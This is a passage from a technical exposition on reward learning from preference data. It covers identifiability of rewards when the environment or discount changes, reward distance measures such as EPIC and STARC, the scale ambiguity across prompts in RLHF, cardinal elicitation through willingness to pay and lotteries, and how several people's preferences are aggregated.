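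Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows how large such disagreements can be. Let P₁ be the old transition probabilities and P₂ the new ones. We can pick any number L(s, a) for each state and action where P₁ and P₂ differ, then redistribute the true reward so that its average under P₂ is L(s, a) in every such case, without changing its averages under P₁.

The proof treats each state and action separately. Let x be the list of rewards for the possible next states. It has to satisfy two linear equations:

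P₁ · x = the average of the true reward under P₁

P₂ · x = L(s, a)

These equations always have a solution, because they could conflict only if P₁ and P₂ were multiples of each other. Both are lists of probabilities that sum to 1, so they would then be equal, and we have assumed they aren't. The rewards for different states and actions are separate entries in the reward function, so we can solve for each state-action pair separately.

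For the gamble, the equations are 0.5x_w + 0.5x_l = 0 and 0.2x_w + 0.8x_l = L, so x_w = −L/0.6 and x_l = L/0.6. With L = 2.4, these are the −4 and +4 used above. With L = 100, they are about −166.7 and +166.7, which would make the gamble look 100 better than it is.

Even a tiny change in the odds can make reward functions that fit the old data disagree about the best choice. If the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.49, gambling is still better under the original reward, since it is worth 4.41 and playing safe is worth 3.6. But if we add 41 to the reward for the step into w and subtract 41 from the reward for the step into l, gambling is worth 3.59 at the new odds, so playing safe is slightly better. Skalse proves that if the transition probabilities change for even one action in one state, some pairs of reward functions compatible with the old data disagree about the new environment as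 much as two reward functions can.

When the odds change only slightly, redistribution can change the best action only if the rewards are large, so knowing a limit on their size would help. If we knew that the rewards for arriving at w and l were between −5 and 5, redistribution could change the value of the gamble by at most 0.1 at a chance of 0.49, which isn't enough to change the best action. At a chance of 0.2, it could change the value by up to 3, which is more than the 1.8 needed to make gambling look as good as playing safe.

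Skalse illustrates the problem with an agent on a grid. When the agent tries to move right on a slippery floor, it goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these results. Another gives 3 for going up and right, and −1 for each of the other two. The second function's average reward is a third of the first's, and the same holds for the other directions of movement, so both rank all policies the same way. If the floor stops being slippery, an agent that tries to move right always goes straight right, which earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

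### Which data the theorem affects

Theorem 4.2 applies to any data that redistribution leaves unchanged, including everything we can compute from the expected return of each action. Examples are comparisons of policies, reported advantages, and the behaviour of experts who act optimally or make Boltzmann mistakes. All of these depend on the reward only through its average for each action, and we can't work out that average under new transition probabilities from the average under the old ones.

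Lotteries over trajectories don't have this problem for reachable transitions, because they let the experimenter ask about winning and losing separately. Unlimited lottery data determines the rewards of these transitions up to shaping and scaling, neither of which depends on the transition probabilities. Any reward function that fits the data therefore ranks all policies correctly, whether the chance is 0.2 or any other value. The same is true for Boltzmann comparisons of single trajectories.

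But her choices between lotteries can't reveal the rewards of transitions that were impossible when she made them. Suppose the safe action now leads to l one time in ten, and that transition has a true reward of 0. Playing safe is then worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, and the gamble, at its old odds, is still better. The reward for the new transition was masked, so a learning algorithm may have given it any value. If that value were 100, playing safe would appear to be worth 13.24. States that were unreachable before, such as the cellar, cause the same problem. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's assumptions where it has no data.

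Skalse and colleagues also point out that Theorem 4.2 is so strong because it allows rewards to depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution alone can't change it, but a milder form of the problem remains. An earlier example lowered the reward for leaving w by 1 and raised the reward for leaving l by 1 without affecting an expert's choices. If both change by 4 instead, to 6 for w and 4 for l, the gamble is still worth 4.5 at even odds. But when the chance of reaching w is 0.2, it is worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4) = 3.96, so gambling again looks better than playing safe.

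This change combines shaping with redistribution. Either alone would make the reward depend on the next state, but the combination does not. The change is a counterexample to a remark by Skalse and colleagues that, for rewards of this restricted form, Boltzmann-noisy experts leave the same ambiguity as Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories. The expert acts exactly as before, but comparing winning with losing would reveal the change, because the difference in return falls from 9 to 1.8.

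### When the discount changes

We might also want to use a learned reward with a different discount, for example because each step takes longer in the new environment. This causes problems even when the reward was learned from lottery data. For example, the shaped reward function from earlier, with a potential of 2 at m, gives 1.8 for arriving at m and 2 for leaving it. With a discount of 0.9, its returns equal those of the true reward.

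If the discount falls to 0.5, playing safe is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 under the true reward, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so gambling is still better. Under the shaped reward, the gamble is also worth 2.5, but playing safe is worth 1.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.8, so playing safe is better. The 1.8 for arriving exactly makes up for a later loss of 2 at the old discount, but at the new discount that loss is worth only 1.

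As with a mistaken discount, each arrival in a state adds an error equal to the state's potential times the difference between the discounts, discounted to the time of arrival. If the agent reached each state equally often and at the same times under every policy, the error would be the same for all policies and their ranking wouldn't change. The ranking can change when actions affect where the agent goes, so Skalse needs to exclude only environments where they never do.

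The table shows which kinds of data determine the ranking of policies after each kind of change. The results in all three rows assume unlimited data, and those in the last row also assume that the person judges a fragment only by the rewards in it.

| Preference data | New odds for reachable transitions | Transitions that used to be impossible | New discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of policies | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
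| Lotteries over whole trajectories | Fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Lotteries over fragments | Fixed | Not fixed | Fixed |

### How serious the ambiguity is

Skalse considers the ambiguity unproblematic as long as the environment stays the same. If an expert makes Boltzmann mistakes and the learner models them correctly, any reward function that fits the expert's behaviour ranks all policies correctly. Most of the data in the earlier sections also determine this ranking. The exceptions are error-free rankings of single trajectories and the behaviour of an expert who never makes mistakes. Such an expert's behaviour shows which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank.

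The difficulty with this reading is that a learned reward is least needed in a fixed environment, where a program can often just copy the expert. One reason to learn her reward instead is to work out what she would want in situations where nobody has seen her act, and the guarantee no longer holds there.

Theorem 4.2 shows that bad reward functions exist among the compatible ones, such as one with −4 for arriving at w and +4 for arriving at l, but it does not show that a sensible algorithm would choose one. The learner that stored advantages as rewards, in the section on partial trajectories, did end up with a reward function of this kind. Its reward differed from the true one only by shaping and redistribution, and the learner kept gambling when the chance of winning fell to 0.2. Storing rewards this way is common, so the concern about transfer applies to ordinary algorithms as well as to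 contrived examples.

### Data from several environments

The experimenter can learn more from comparisons of policies if the person makes them in more than one environment. Suppose he can change the odds of the gamble and ask her each time whether she would rather gamble or play safe. At a chance of 0.2 she chooses to play safe, which rules out the reward function with −4 and +4. If he keeps halving the interval as he did with lotteries, he finds that she switches at 0.4. When he controls the odds, comparisons of policies can be as informative as choices between lotteries.

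Skalse and colleagues prove the general principle that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone whenever each can detect some change that the other can't. A redistribution that is undetectable in two environments must preserve the average reward under both sets of odds. For the gamble, the changes x_w and x_l must satisfy 0.5x_w + 0.5x_l = 0 and 0.2x_w + 0.8x_l = 0, so both must be zero. In this example, if a noisy expert with a known β acts in both environments, only shaping remains undetectable. An action with five possible results would need five sets of odds, none of which is a weighted combination of the others.

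Skalse and colleagues cite two works that use several environments in this way. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh study a program that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person demonstrates what she wants whenever the program does worse than she would have. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch consider noisy experts and rewards that depend on the state and the action. They show that two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors are enough to identify the reward up to an added constant if only constant potentials can produce the same change to the rewards in both environments.

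The example doesn't meet this condition if only the discount changes. Raising the rewards for leaving m, w and l by 1 raises all three returns equally at any discount, because every prize comes at the same time. If some prizes came earlier than others, a second discount would reveal more.

Using several environments also requires the person to have the same reward function in all of them and to know how they differ. If the chance of winning drops to 0.2 and she still believes it is 0.5, she will keep gambling. A learner that assumes she knows the new odds will infer that she doesn't much mind losing.

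### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

When researchers test a learning algorithm on a problem with a known reward, they need to measure how close the learned reward is to the known one. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, as we have seen. In 2021, Adam Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that ignores shaping and positive scaling. They also proved that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much worse a policy optimized for one can perform under the other, compared with the best policy for that other reward.

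EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it can't account for next-state redistribution, which depends on them. It assigns a positive distance between the true reward and the one with −4 and +4, although the two agree about every policy at even odds. This is a flaw if we only care about the original environment, but it is useful if the reward will also be used at other odds.

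Skalse describes a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) that does use the transition probabilities. One way to calculate such a distance between two reward functions is to choose any fixed policy and replace the reward for each action with its advantage under that policy, which removes the effects of shaping and redistribution. The calculation then divides each list of advantages by its overall size, which removes the scale, and measures the distance between the two lists.

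In the example, suppose the policy gambles or plays safe with equal probability. When the chance of winning the gamble is 0.5, the policy's expected return under the true reward is 4.05, so playing safe has an advantage of −0.45 and gambling one of 0.45. The altered reward gives the same advantages, so the distance between the two reward functions is 0. When the chance of winning is 0.2, the true reward gives advantages of 0.9 for playing safe and −0.9 for gambling, while the altered reward gives −0.3 and 0.3. Dividing each pair of advantages by its size makes the two pairs exact opposites, so the distance is 1, the maximum.

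Skalse proves that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from comparing policies with the learned reward. When one policy looks at least as good as another under the learned reward, the loss is how much worse it is under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. This loss is never more than a constant times the distance, and there are always two policies for which it is at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, but only for the transition probabilities and discount used to calculate the distance.

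Neither distance makes the data less ambiguous. To calculate one, we need both reward functions, and with a real person we don't have the true one. We can still use the distances to measure how much the reward functions compatible with the data disagree about a new environment before we rely on any of them there.

### Choosing one reward from the compatible set

If no more data are available, we still have to choose a policy for the new environment. In 2025, Filippo Lazzati and co-authors proposed planning with the average reward over a bounded part of the set of compatible reward functions. The full set has no average because it extends infinitely far in some directions. A policy's expected return is linear in the rewards, so its expected return under the average reward equals its average expected return over the bounded part. The policy that is best under the average reward therefore also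 does best on average across the bounded part.

Suppose we know everything about the example except how the reward for gambling is divided between its outcomes. The step into w gives x and the step into l gives −x, where x can be anything from −5 to 5. Weighting these values equally gives an average of x = 0. If the chance of reaching w is 0.2, the gamble is worth 1.8 under this average, so we play safe. This is right if she cares only about the final prizes. But if her true reward has x = −4, the gamble is worth 4.2 to her and we make the wrong choice. The average is a reasonable default, but it depends on the bounds and weights we chose. Her answers don't support it over any other value of x.

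A more cautious rule would choose the policy with the best worst case. When the chance of winning is 0.2, this rule also chooses to play safe, but at 0.45 the two rules give different answers. The gamble is then worth 4.05 − 0.1x, which is 4.05 on average and 3.55 at worst, while playing safe is worth 3.6. Gambling is therefore better on average, but playing safe has the better worst case. More comparisons of policies at the old odds can't settle which choice is right for her, but one question about a lottery with a 45% chance of winning can.

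## Comparing chatbot answers within and across prompts

To train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually show a person a prompt and two answers, and ask which answer is better. The prompt is the starting state, each word the chatbot writes is an action, and a finished answer completes the trajectory. Usually only the finished answer is rewarded, so the return is a single score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. A reward model, a language model adapted to output a score, learns r from the comparisons, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

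We can turn the running example into a chatbot problem by making the starting state a question about the dose of a medicine, with three possible answers. The correct dose is worth 9, advice to ask a pharmacist is worth 3.6, and a wrong dose is worth 0. The second starting state, which had two routes, becomes a request for a cover letter, where a polished letter is worth 6 and a clumsy one is worth 2.

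### What comparisons within one prompt leave open

If the person never makes a mistake, her comparisons reveal only the order of the answers to each prompt. Two reward functions r and r′ fit the same comparisons if and only if r′(x, y) = f_x(r(x, y)) for some increasing function f_x, which may differ between prompts. An answer gets only one score, unlike a trajectory of repeated rounds, so advice to ask a pharmacist could have any score between 0 and 9.

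With Boltzmann noise and a known β, the comparisons reveal every difference in score within a prompt, so the only undetectable change is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x),

where the shift b(x) may be different for each prompt. Earlier, only equal-start shaping was undetectable, but that result relied on comparisons between trajectories from different starting states, which these developers don't collect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to impose a normalization. For example, we could set the average score for each prompt to 0, which fixes b(x) by convention.

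Suppose the person instead chooses between lotteries over answers to the same prompt, such as a 40% chance of the correct dose and a 60% chance of the wrong one. The argument with two reference points applies to each prompt separately, so her choices leave open

r′(x, y) = a(x)r(x, y) + b(x),

with a separate positive scale a(x) and a separate shift b(x) for each prompt. This is more than Boltzmann comparisons leave open, because the Boltzmann formula uses the same β for every prompt and so gives all prompts a common unit. If people are more careful about medicine than about cover letters, β varies with the prompt. Without knowing how it varies, we are left with the same ambiguity as with lotteries.

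The table shows how many numbers each kind of data identifies among the example's five scores. The last two rows cover lotteries that involve both prompts.

| Preference data | Undetectable changes | Numbers identified |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free rankings within each prompt | Any increasing function f_x for each prompt | 0 |
| Lotteries within each prompt | a(x) and b(x) for each prompt | 1 |
| Boltzmann comparisons within each prompt, one unknown β | One common scale, b(x) for each prompt | 2 |
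| Boltzmann comparisons within each prompt, known β | b(x) for each prompt | 3 |
| Lotteries over chatbots that answer both prompts | One common scale, b(x) for each prompt | 2 |
| Lotteries that also vary which prompt comes up | One common scale, one common shift | 3 |

### Why prompts don't share a unit

Two starting states must be rescaled by the same factor if both lead to a common state that has two continuations with different returns. Call the difference d, and suppose it takes n steps to reach the common state from the first start. The rewards on the way there are the same for both continuations, so they cancel, and the difference seen from the first start is γⁿd. Rescaling by a(1) multiplies this by a(1), so the difference between the continuations must become a(1)d. The same argument from the second start gives a(2)d. A reward function assigns only one return to each continuation,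 so a(1) = a(2).

In the original example, suppose that both starts lead to m, where one final action is worth 4 and the other 1. After one step of discounting, they are worth 3.6 and 0.9, a difference of 2.7. Lotteries from the first start show that this is 30% of the difference between winning and losing, and lotteries from the second show that it is 67.5% of the difference between the two routes. The difference between the routes is therefore 0.3/0.675, or 44%, of the difference between winning and losing, which matches the true ratio of 4/9. If both final actions were worth 4, the difference between them would be zero, and we couldn't use it to compare the other two differences.

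Different chatbot prompts never lead to a common state, because the state is the whole text so far, including the prompt. The same answer, such as "Yes, that is safe", may be good for one question and fatal for another. We can therefore multiply all the scores for one prompt by any positive number without changing the scores for any other prompt.

In practice, a single reward model scores the answers to all prompts, so its parameters tie the scores together. This is an assumption about the form of the reward, and it can do harm. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) describes a theorem about reward models that are linear in fixed features of the answer. Even with complete comparison data, fitting such a model can give an answer a higher score than one that every annotator prefers to it. Because the same few parameters must fit all comparisons, fitting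 the rest may mean getting a unanimous one wrong.

Developers could also ask people to compare answers to different prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that such comparisons are better than comparisons restricted to a single prompt. Under the Boltzmann formula, comparisons across prompts would replace the separate shift for each prompt with one common shift. But it isn't obvious what a person means when she prefers a polished cover letter to advice to ask a pharmacist. She may be judging how well each answers its own prompt rather than how much each matters to her.

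### When the missing numbers matter

Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Let π₀(y | x) be the original model's probability of answer y, and π(y | x) the new one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(π/π₀). The developers choose π to maximize the expected score minus λ times this divergence. For each prompt, define

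π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into λ log Z(x) minus λ times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Adding b(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/λ), so the factor cancels. The scale a(x) doesn't cancel, because multiplying the scores by a(x) has the same effect as dividing λ by a(x) for that prompt. Suppose the original model gives the three answers about the medicine equal probability, and λ is 3. The new model then gives the correct dose 82% of the time and the wrong dose 4% of the time. If we halve the scores, it gives the wrong dose 14% of the time, and if we double them, 0.2% of the time. We can't determine which of these policies is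 right from lotteries within the prompt.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put the answers in the right order, since its purpose is to find the good ones. That is true if the chatbot writes several answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) note in *The Sign Estimator* that with a KL penalty, two reward functions that put the answers in the same order generally lead to different policies. They lead to the same family of policies if one is a positive multiple of the other, because changing λ compensates for the difference in scale, but no single λ can compensate for a scale that varies from prompt to prompt.

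Even without a penalty, the scale matters when a model can't give its best answer to every prompt. Suppose only two chatbots are feasible. Chatbot A gives the correct dose and writes a clumsy letter, for a total of 11. Chatbot B recommends a pharmacist and writes a polished letter, for a total of 9.6. If both prompts are equally common, A is better. Doubling the scores for the letters doesn't change which answer is preferred within either prompt, but it raises A's total to 13 and B's to 15.6, so B now ranks higher. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would change both totals equally and leave the ranking the same. It would cause errors if someone compared raw scores across prompts, for example by keeping only the training answers that score above 5.

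Such trade-offs occur in ordinary training. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while training a chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons to adjust the chatbot without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

### An impossibility theorem

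Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences between whole chatbots, where a chatbot assigns a distribution over answers to each prompt. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they can be represented by a function r that scores answers to prompts, and a chatbot's value is the sum over prompts of its expected score. The scores in r already account for how common each prompt is. They prove that r is unique up to one common scale and a separate shift for each prompt. We found the same ambiguity for lotteries that had to respect a coin toss over starting states, and the reason is the same, because every chatbot has to answer every prompt.

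Their Theorem 4.1 is that no algorithm that uses only error-free comparisons within prompts can always find the best feasible chatbot. The proof uses two chatbots that differ on two prompts, with the first chatbot better on one prompt and the second better on the other. Two developers agree about which answers are better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers the first chatbot and the other prefers the second. Both developers provide the same data, so any such algorithm chooses the same chatbot for both, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

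Whitfill and Slocum present this as a limit of ordinal data, but their proof also applies to cardinal data about the answers to a single prompt, because the two developers agree about all lotteries over those answers. Neither kind of data shows how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another. The theorem concerns the worst case, though. If one feasible chatbot gives the best answer to every prompt, rankings are enough to find it.

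In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) model a chatbot that has learned m strategies for answering questions but can't recognize exactly which strategy suits each question. They prove that, for any such chatbot and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which even unlimited error-free comparisons lead to a result worse than the best possible by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This holds even if the utilities of all strategies on each question sum to 1. Fixing the scale for each prompt therefore doesn't prevent this loss when the data are rankings, because the differences in utility between answers are still unknown.

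The comparisons work like an election with one vote per question. A strategy that does fairly well on every question but is rarely the best can lose, even if it has the highest total score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, where a model stops to check and correct its reasoning, is such a strategy. For each of 50 questions, they generated two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. A language model acting as an annotator preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Human annotators might choose differently, but the preference is understandable, because checking adds nothing for a reader when the answer was right anyway.

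### Why choice frequencies may not supply the exchange rate

Boltzmann comparisons with one shared β would escape the impossibility theorem, because their log-odds measure all prompts in the same unit. Whitfill and Slocum object that how often an answer wins may not reflect how much the difference matters. For example, people might choose the better answer 99% of the time both when it corrects an obvious spelling mistake and when it replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. The log-odds would be 4.6 in both cases, so the formula would value the two improvements equally. Whitfill and Slocum add that most data sets contain only one comparison of each pair, which doesn't show how often an answer wins.

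The exact noise formula matters too. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a person chooses the first answer with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂), where the utilities u₁ and u₂ are positive and enter directly instead of through an exponential. Multiplying all utilities for one prompt by the same number leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scale a(x) again cannot be detected. They prove that the loss from training on such comparisons can grow in proportion to m, which is faster than √m.

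However, a little cardinal information is enough to limit the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem from voting theory by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues, which shows that asking a number of cardinal questions proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the loss below a constant factor.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal information by asking for willingness to pay. A labeller picks the better of two answers and states the most she would pay to get it instead of the other. The learning algorithm then looks for scores whose differences match the stated payments as closely as possible. If people value money linearly and state their payments accurately, unlimited data of this kind always lead to the best feasible chatbot, because a dollar is the same unit for every prompt.

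Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave over 25,000 judgments on conversations from two public data sets. They reported informally that each label took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. One labeller gave a judgment of 6.34 when comparing a full explanation with a bare error code as answers to a question about data structures. Two adequate descriptions of the nuclear family received a judgment of 0.13.

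To check that the payments contain information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on payments and another with ordinary DPO. On held-out pairs, the model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error in predicting payments. This shows that payments follow patterns that a model can learn and that ordinary comparisons don't reveal well. The test favours the model trained on payments, since its training minimizes the same squared error. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is flawed because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. That argument is weak, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two answers and doesn't assume anything about how differences in value vary across pairs.

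In the most direct test, the two candidate chatbots differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each chatbot as a whole. Training on payments selected the chatbot the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the rates were 92% and 33%. (These sum to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when a labeller was indifferent.) These results are the best evidence that the payments reflect labellers' preferences, although labellers had just stated their payments and may have chosen a chatbot by adding them up.

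A second experiment replaced people with an existing reward model and used the exact differences between its scores as the payments. Training on these differences gave a 50% higher average score than training on the choices alone, but people's payments are never this exact. The third experiment used people's payments to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Measure | Trained on choices (DPO) | Trained on payments |
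|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by another language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the model trained on payments gets about as many pairs right but does better on those that matter more. However, the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report no standard errors for them. Their statement that the model wins almost 55% more battles in the last row is accurate, but the difference is 2.1 percentage points. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other. The advantage also varies with the strength of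 the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, the first row becomes 50% against 65%, and with a stronger one both models score 34%. The advantage in the row weighted by payment remains at all three strengths.

### Testing the assumptions about money

Value is linear in money if each extra dollar a person pays is worth as much to her as the last. Suppose instead that the w dollars she pays are worth w + w²/10 to her, because larger payments come out of things she needs more. She would then pay $5.72 for an improvement worth 9 and $3.06 for one worth 4. She prefers one improvement worth 9 to two worth 4 each, since 9 is more than 8. But adding up the payments ranks the two smaller improvements higher, because two payments of $3.06 total $6.12. The error is negligible for small sums, but it leads the method to undervalue the large improvements it should find.

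An experimenter can test this with three answers to one prompt: a wrong dose, advice to ask a pharmacist, and the correct dose. If value is linear in money, the payment for replacing the wrong dose with the correct one should equal the sum of the payments for replacing the wrong dose with the advice and the advice with the correct dose. The person above would pay $5.72 for the whole improvement but $2.81 and $3.89 for its two parts, a total of $6.70.

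The labellers didn't actually pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this with a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues, which they read as showing that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. But people in such studies usually value goods for themselves, whereas the labellers were valuing answers to strangers' questions. The labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which rewards guessing what the others will say. Even so, they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set. Some labellers didn't use money and instead rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

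An experimenter can find the exchange rate between prompts without money by using lotteries that mix them. Suppose the current chatbot gives the wrong dose and writes a clumsy letter. The experimenter offers the person a choice between two upgrades. One certainly improves the letter, and the other corrects the dose with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. If the better letter is worth 4 and the correct dose 9, she is indifferent when 9p = 4, or p ≈ 0.44. Her indifference point puts the rewards for both prompts in the same unit. The shifts stay unknown because the chatbot answers both prompts under either upgrade, but they don't affect which chatbot is best.

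This method makes the usual assumption that the person ranks lotteries by expected value, but it doesn't require value to be linear in money. Finding each indifference point takes several questions, whereas eliciting a payment takes one. Lotteries also become awkward when the stakes are very unequal. In an illustration by Whitfill and Slocum, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and a stylistic improvement 0.2, so the person would have to judge a probability of 0.2%. They mention lottery choices as a possible way to elicit cardinal judgments in future work.

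Other researchers look for signals of preference strength that are easier to collect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits reward models to graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". These labels can be used to compare preference strength across prompts only if "significantly better" means the same difference for a medical question as for a cover letter. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to choose, assuming that they choose faster when their preference is stronger. On synthetic data, it recovered differences in utility better than the Bradley-Terry model did, but its advantage shrank as the timing became noisier. People also notice a spelling mistake quickly, so a fast choice may again show that a difference is obvious rather than important.

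### Adding up several people's preferences

So far, one person's preferences have determined which chatbot is best. Real training data come from many people who disagree, and a common goal is to maximize the sum of their utilities. A theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 supports this goal. If each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If it also treats people symmetrically, the weights are equal.

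By Harsanyi's theorem, we can add people's weighted utilities, but equal weights have no definite meaning until we choose a unit of utility for each person. A person's choices between lotteries don't determine that unit, and doubling her utilities has the same effect on the sum as doubling her weight.

Money provides a common unit but gives more weight to people who can afford to pay more. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this by dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, so that everyone's judgments have the same spread. They justify this by noting that rescaling r doesn't change the preferences it represents. That is true for one person. But when several people's judgments train the same model, the rescaling determines how much influence each person has, and a labeller who thinks few of the differences matter gets as much as one who thinks many do.

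Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward function, as if they all came from one person. Aouad and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1, and 30% prefer B to A by 10. With β = 1, people in the majority choose A 73% of the time and people in the minority almost never do, so A wins 51% of all comparisons. The fitted reward therefore favours A, although on average people prefer B by 2.3. If the minority preferred B by 1,000, the fitted reward would be practically the same, because they already choose B almost every time.

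Aouad and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is proportional to how unpredictable her choices are, so people with the strongest preferences count least. Halpern and colleagues add that no method using only the pooled win rates can recover the average utility in general, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same win rates.

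Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which uses only the majority winner of each pair of answers and fits the reward function that agrees with these majorities as often as possible. It assumes that people's values are symmetric around the average, so that everyone who differs from the average has an equally common mirror image who differs by the same amounts in the opposite direction. If two answers have the same average utility, people and their mirror images cancel out and each answer wins half the time. If one answer has a higher average utility, it wins more than half the time.

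The sign estimator recovers only the order of the average utilities. If utility is linear in known features of the answer, and the comparisons are varied enough, it also recovers the ratios of the differences, both within and across prompts. The common unit comes from the linearity assumption. The estimator doesn't solve the example with A and B, because that population isn't symmetric. A majority still prefers A, so the estimator ranks A higher, as standard RLHF does.

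Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. Compared with standard RLHF, the estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average utility from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average from 12% to 8%. The simulated population wasn't symmetric, so the method can help even when its symmetry assumption fails, although 41° is still a large error.

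Asking each person more than one question would help more. If each person makes a single comparison and the two answers win equally often, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences are distributed in the population. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity, in which disagreement between people who must pick one of two answers can reflect either lasting differences between them or ties that the forced choice hides. Letting them answer "neither" would separate some of these cases, but it wouldn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

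## Putting lotteries to real people

The identification results for lotteries assume that a person answers consistently about any gamble an experimenter can describe. Decision analysts ask people about gambles, and since the 1950s economists have tested whether the answers obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

### The standard gamble

The usual procedure is the standard gamble, the same search that gave the safe trajectory a utility of 0.4. The analyst asks the person which outcomes are best and worst. For each of the others, he varies the odds of a lottery between these two until she finds the lottery as good as getting that outcome for certain. The lottery's probability of the best outcome at that point is the utility of the outcome being measured, on a scale from 0 to 1.

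Most real problems have too many outcomes to measure each one like this. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, ask only about the rewards that could still change the decision. Their method starts with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each state and action. A "bound query" asks whether one of these rewards is at least b. People find it hard to put numbers on how much they want something, so Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing the query as a standard gamble. Suppose we know that leaving w is worth 10, leaving l is worth 0, and the reward for leaving m lies in between. "Is it at least 5?" then becomes a choice between taking the final step out of m for certain and taking the final step out of either w or l, with equal probability. The answer moves one of the two bounds on the reward for leaving m to 5.

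The method uses regret to decide when to stop asking questions. A policy's regret under a given reward function is how much less it earns than the best policy for that function. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss over all the reward functions that her answers still allow. The method recommends the policy with the smallest maximum regret, and the questions can stop when this "minimax regret" is acceptably low. If it reaches zero, the recommended policy is optimal for every reward function that remains.

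If the chance of winning in the running example is 45%, the gamble is worth 4.05. The true reward for leaving m is 4, and each query tests the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Query | Answer | Remaining range for leaving m | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 to 10 | 2.23 |
| At least 5? | No | 0 to 5 | 0.41 |
| At least 2.5? | Yes | 2.5 to 5 | 0.36 |
| At least 3.75? | Yes | 3.75 to 5 | 0.27 |
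| At least 4.375? | No | 3.75 to 4.375 | 0 |

After the last answer, we still don't know the reward exactly, but playing safe is worth at most 3.94, so gambling is certainly better. Someone willing to accept a loss of 0.5 could have stopped after a single answer.

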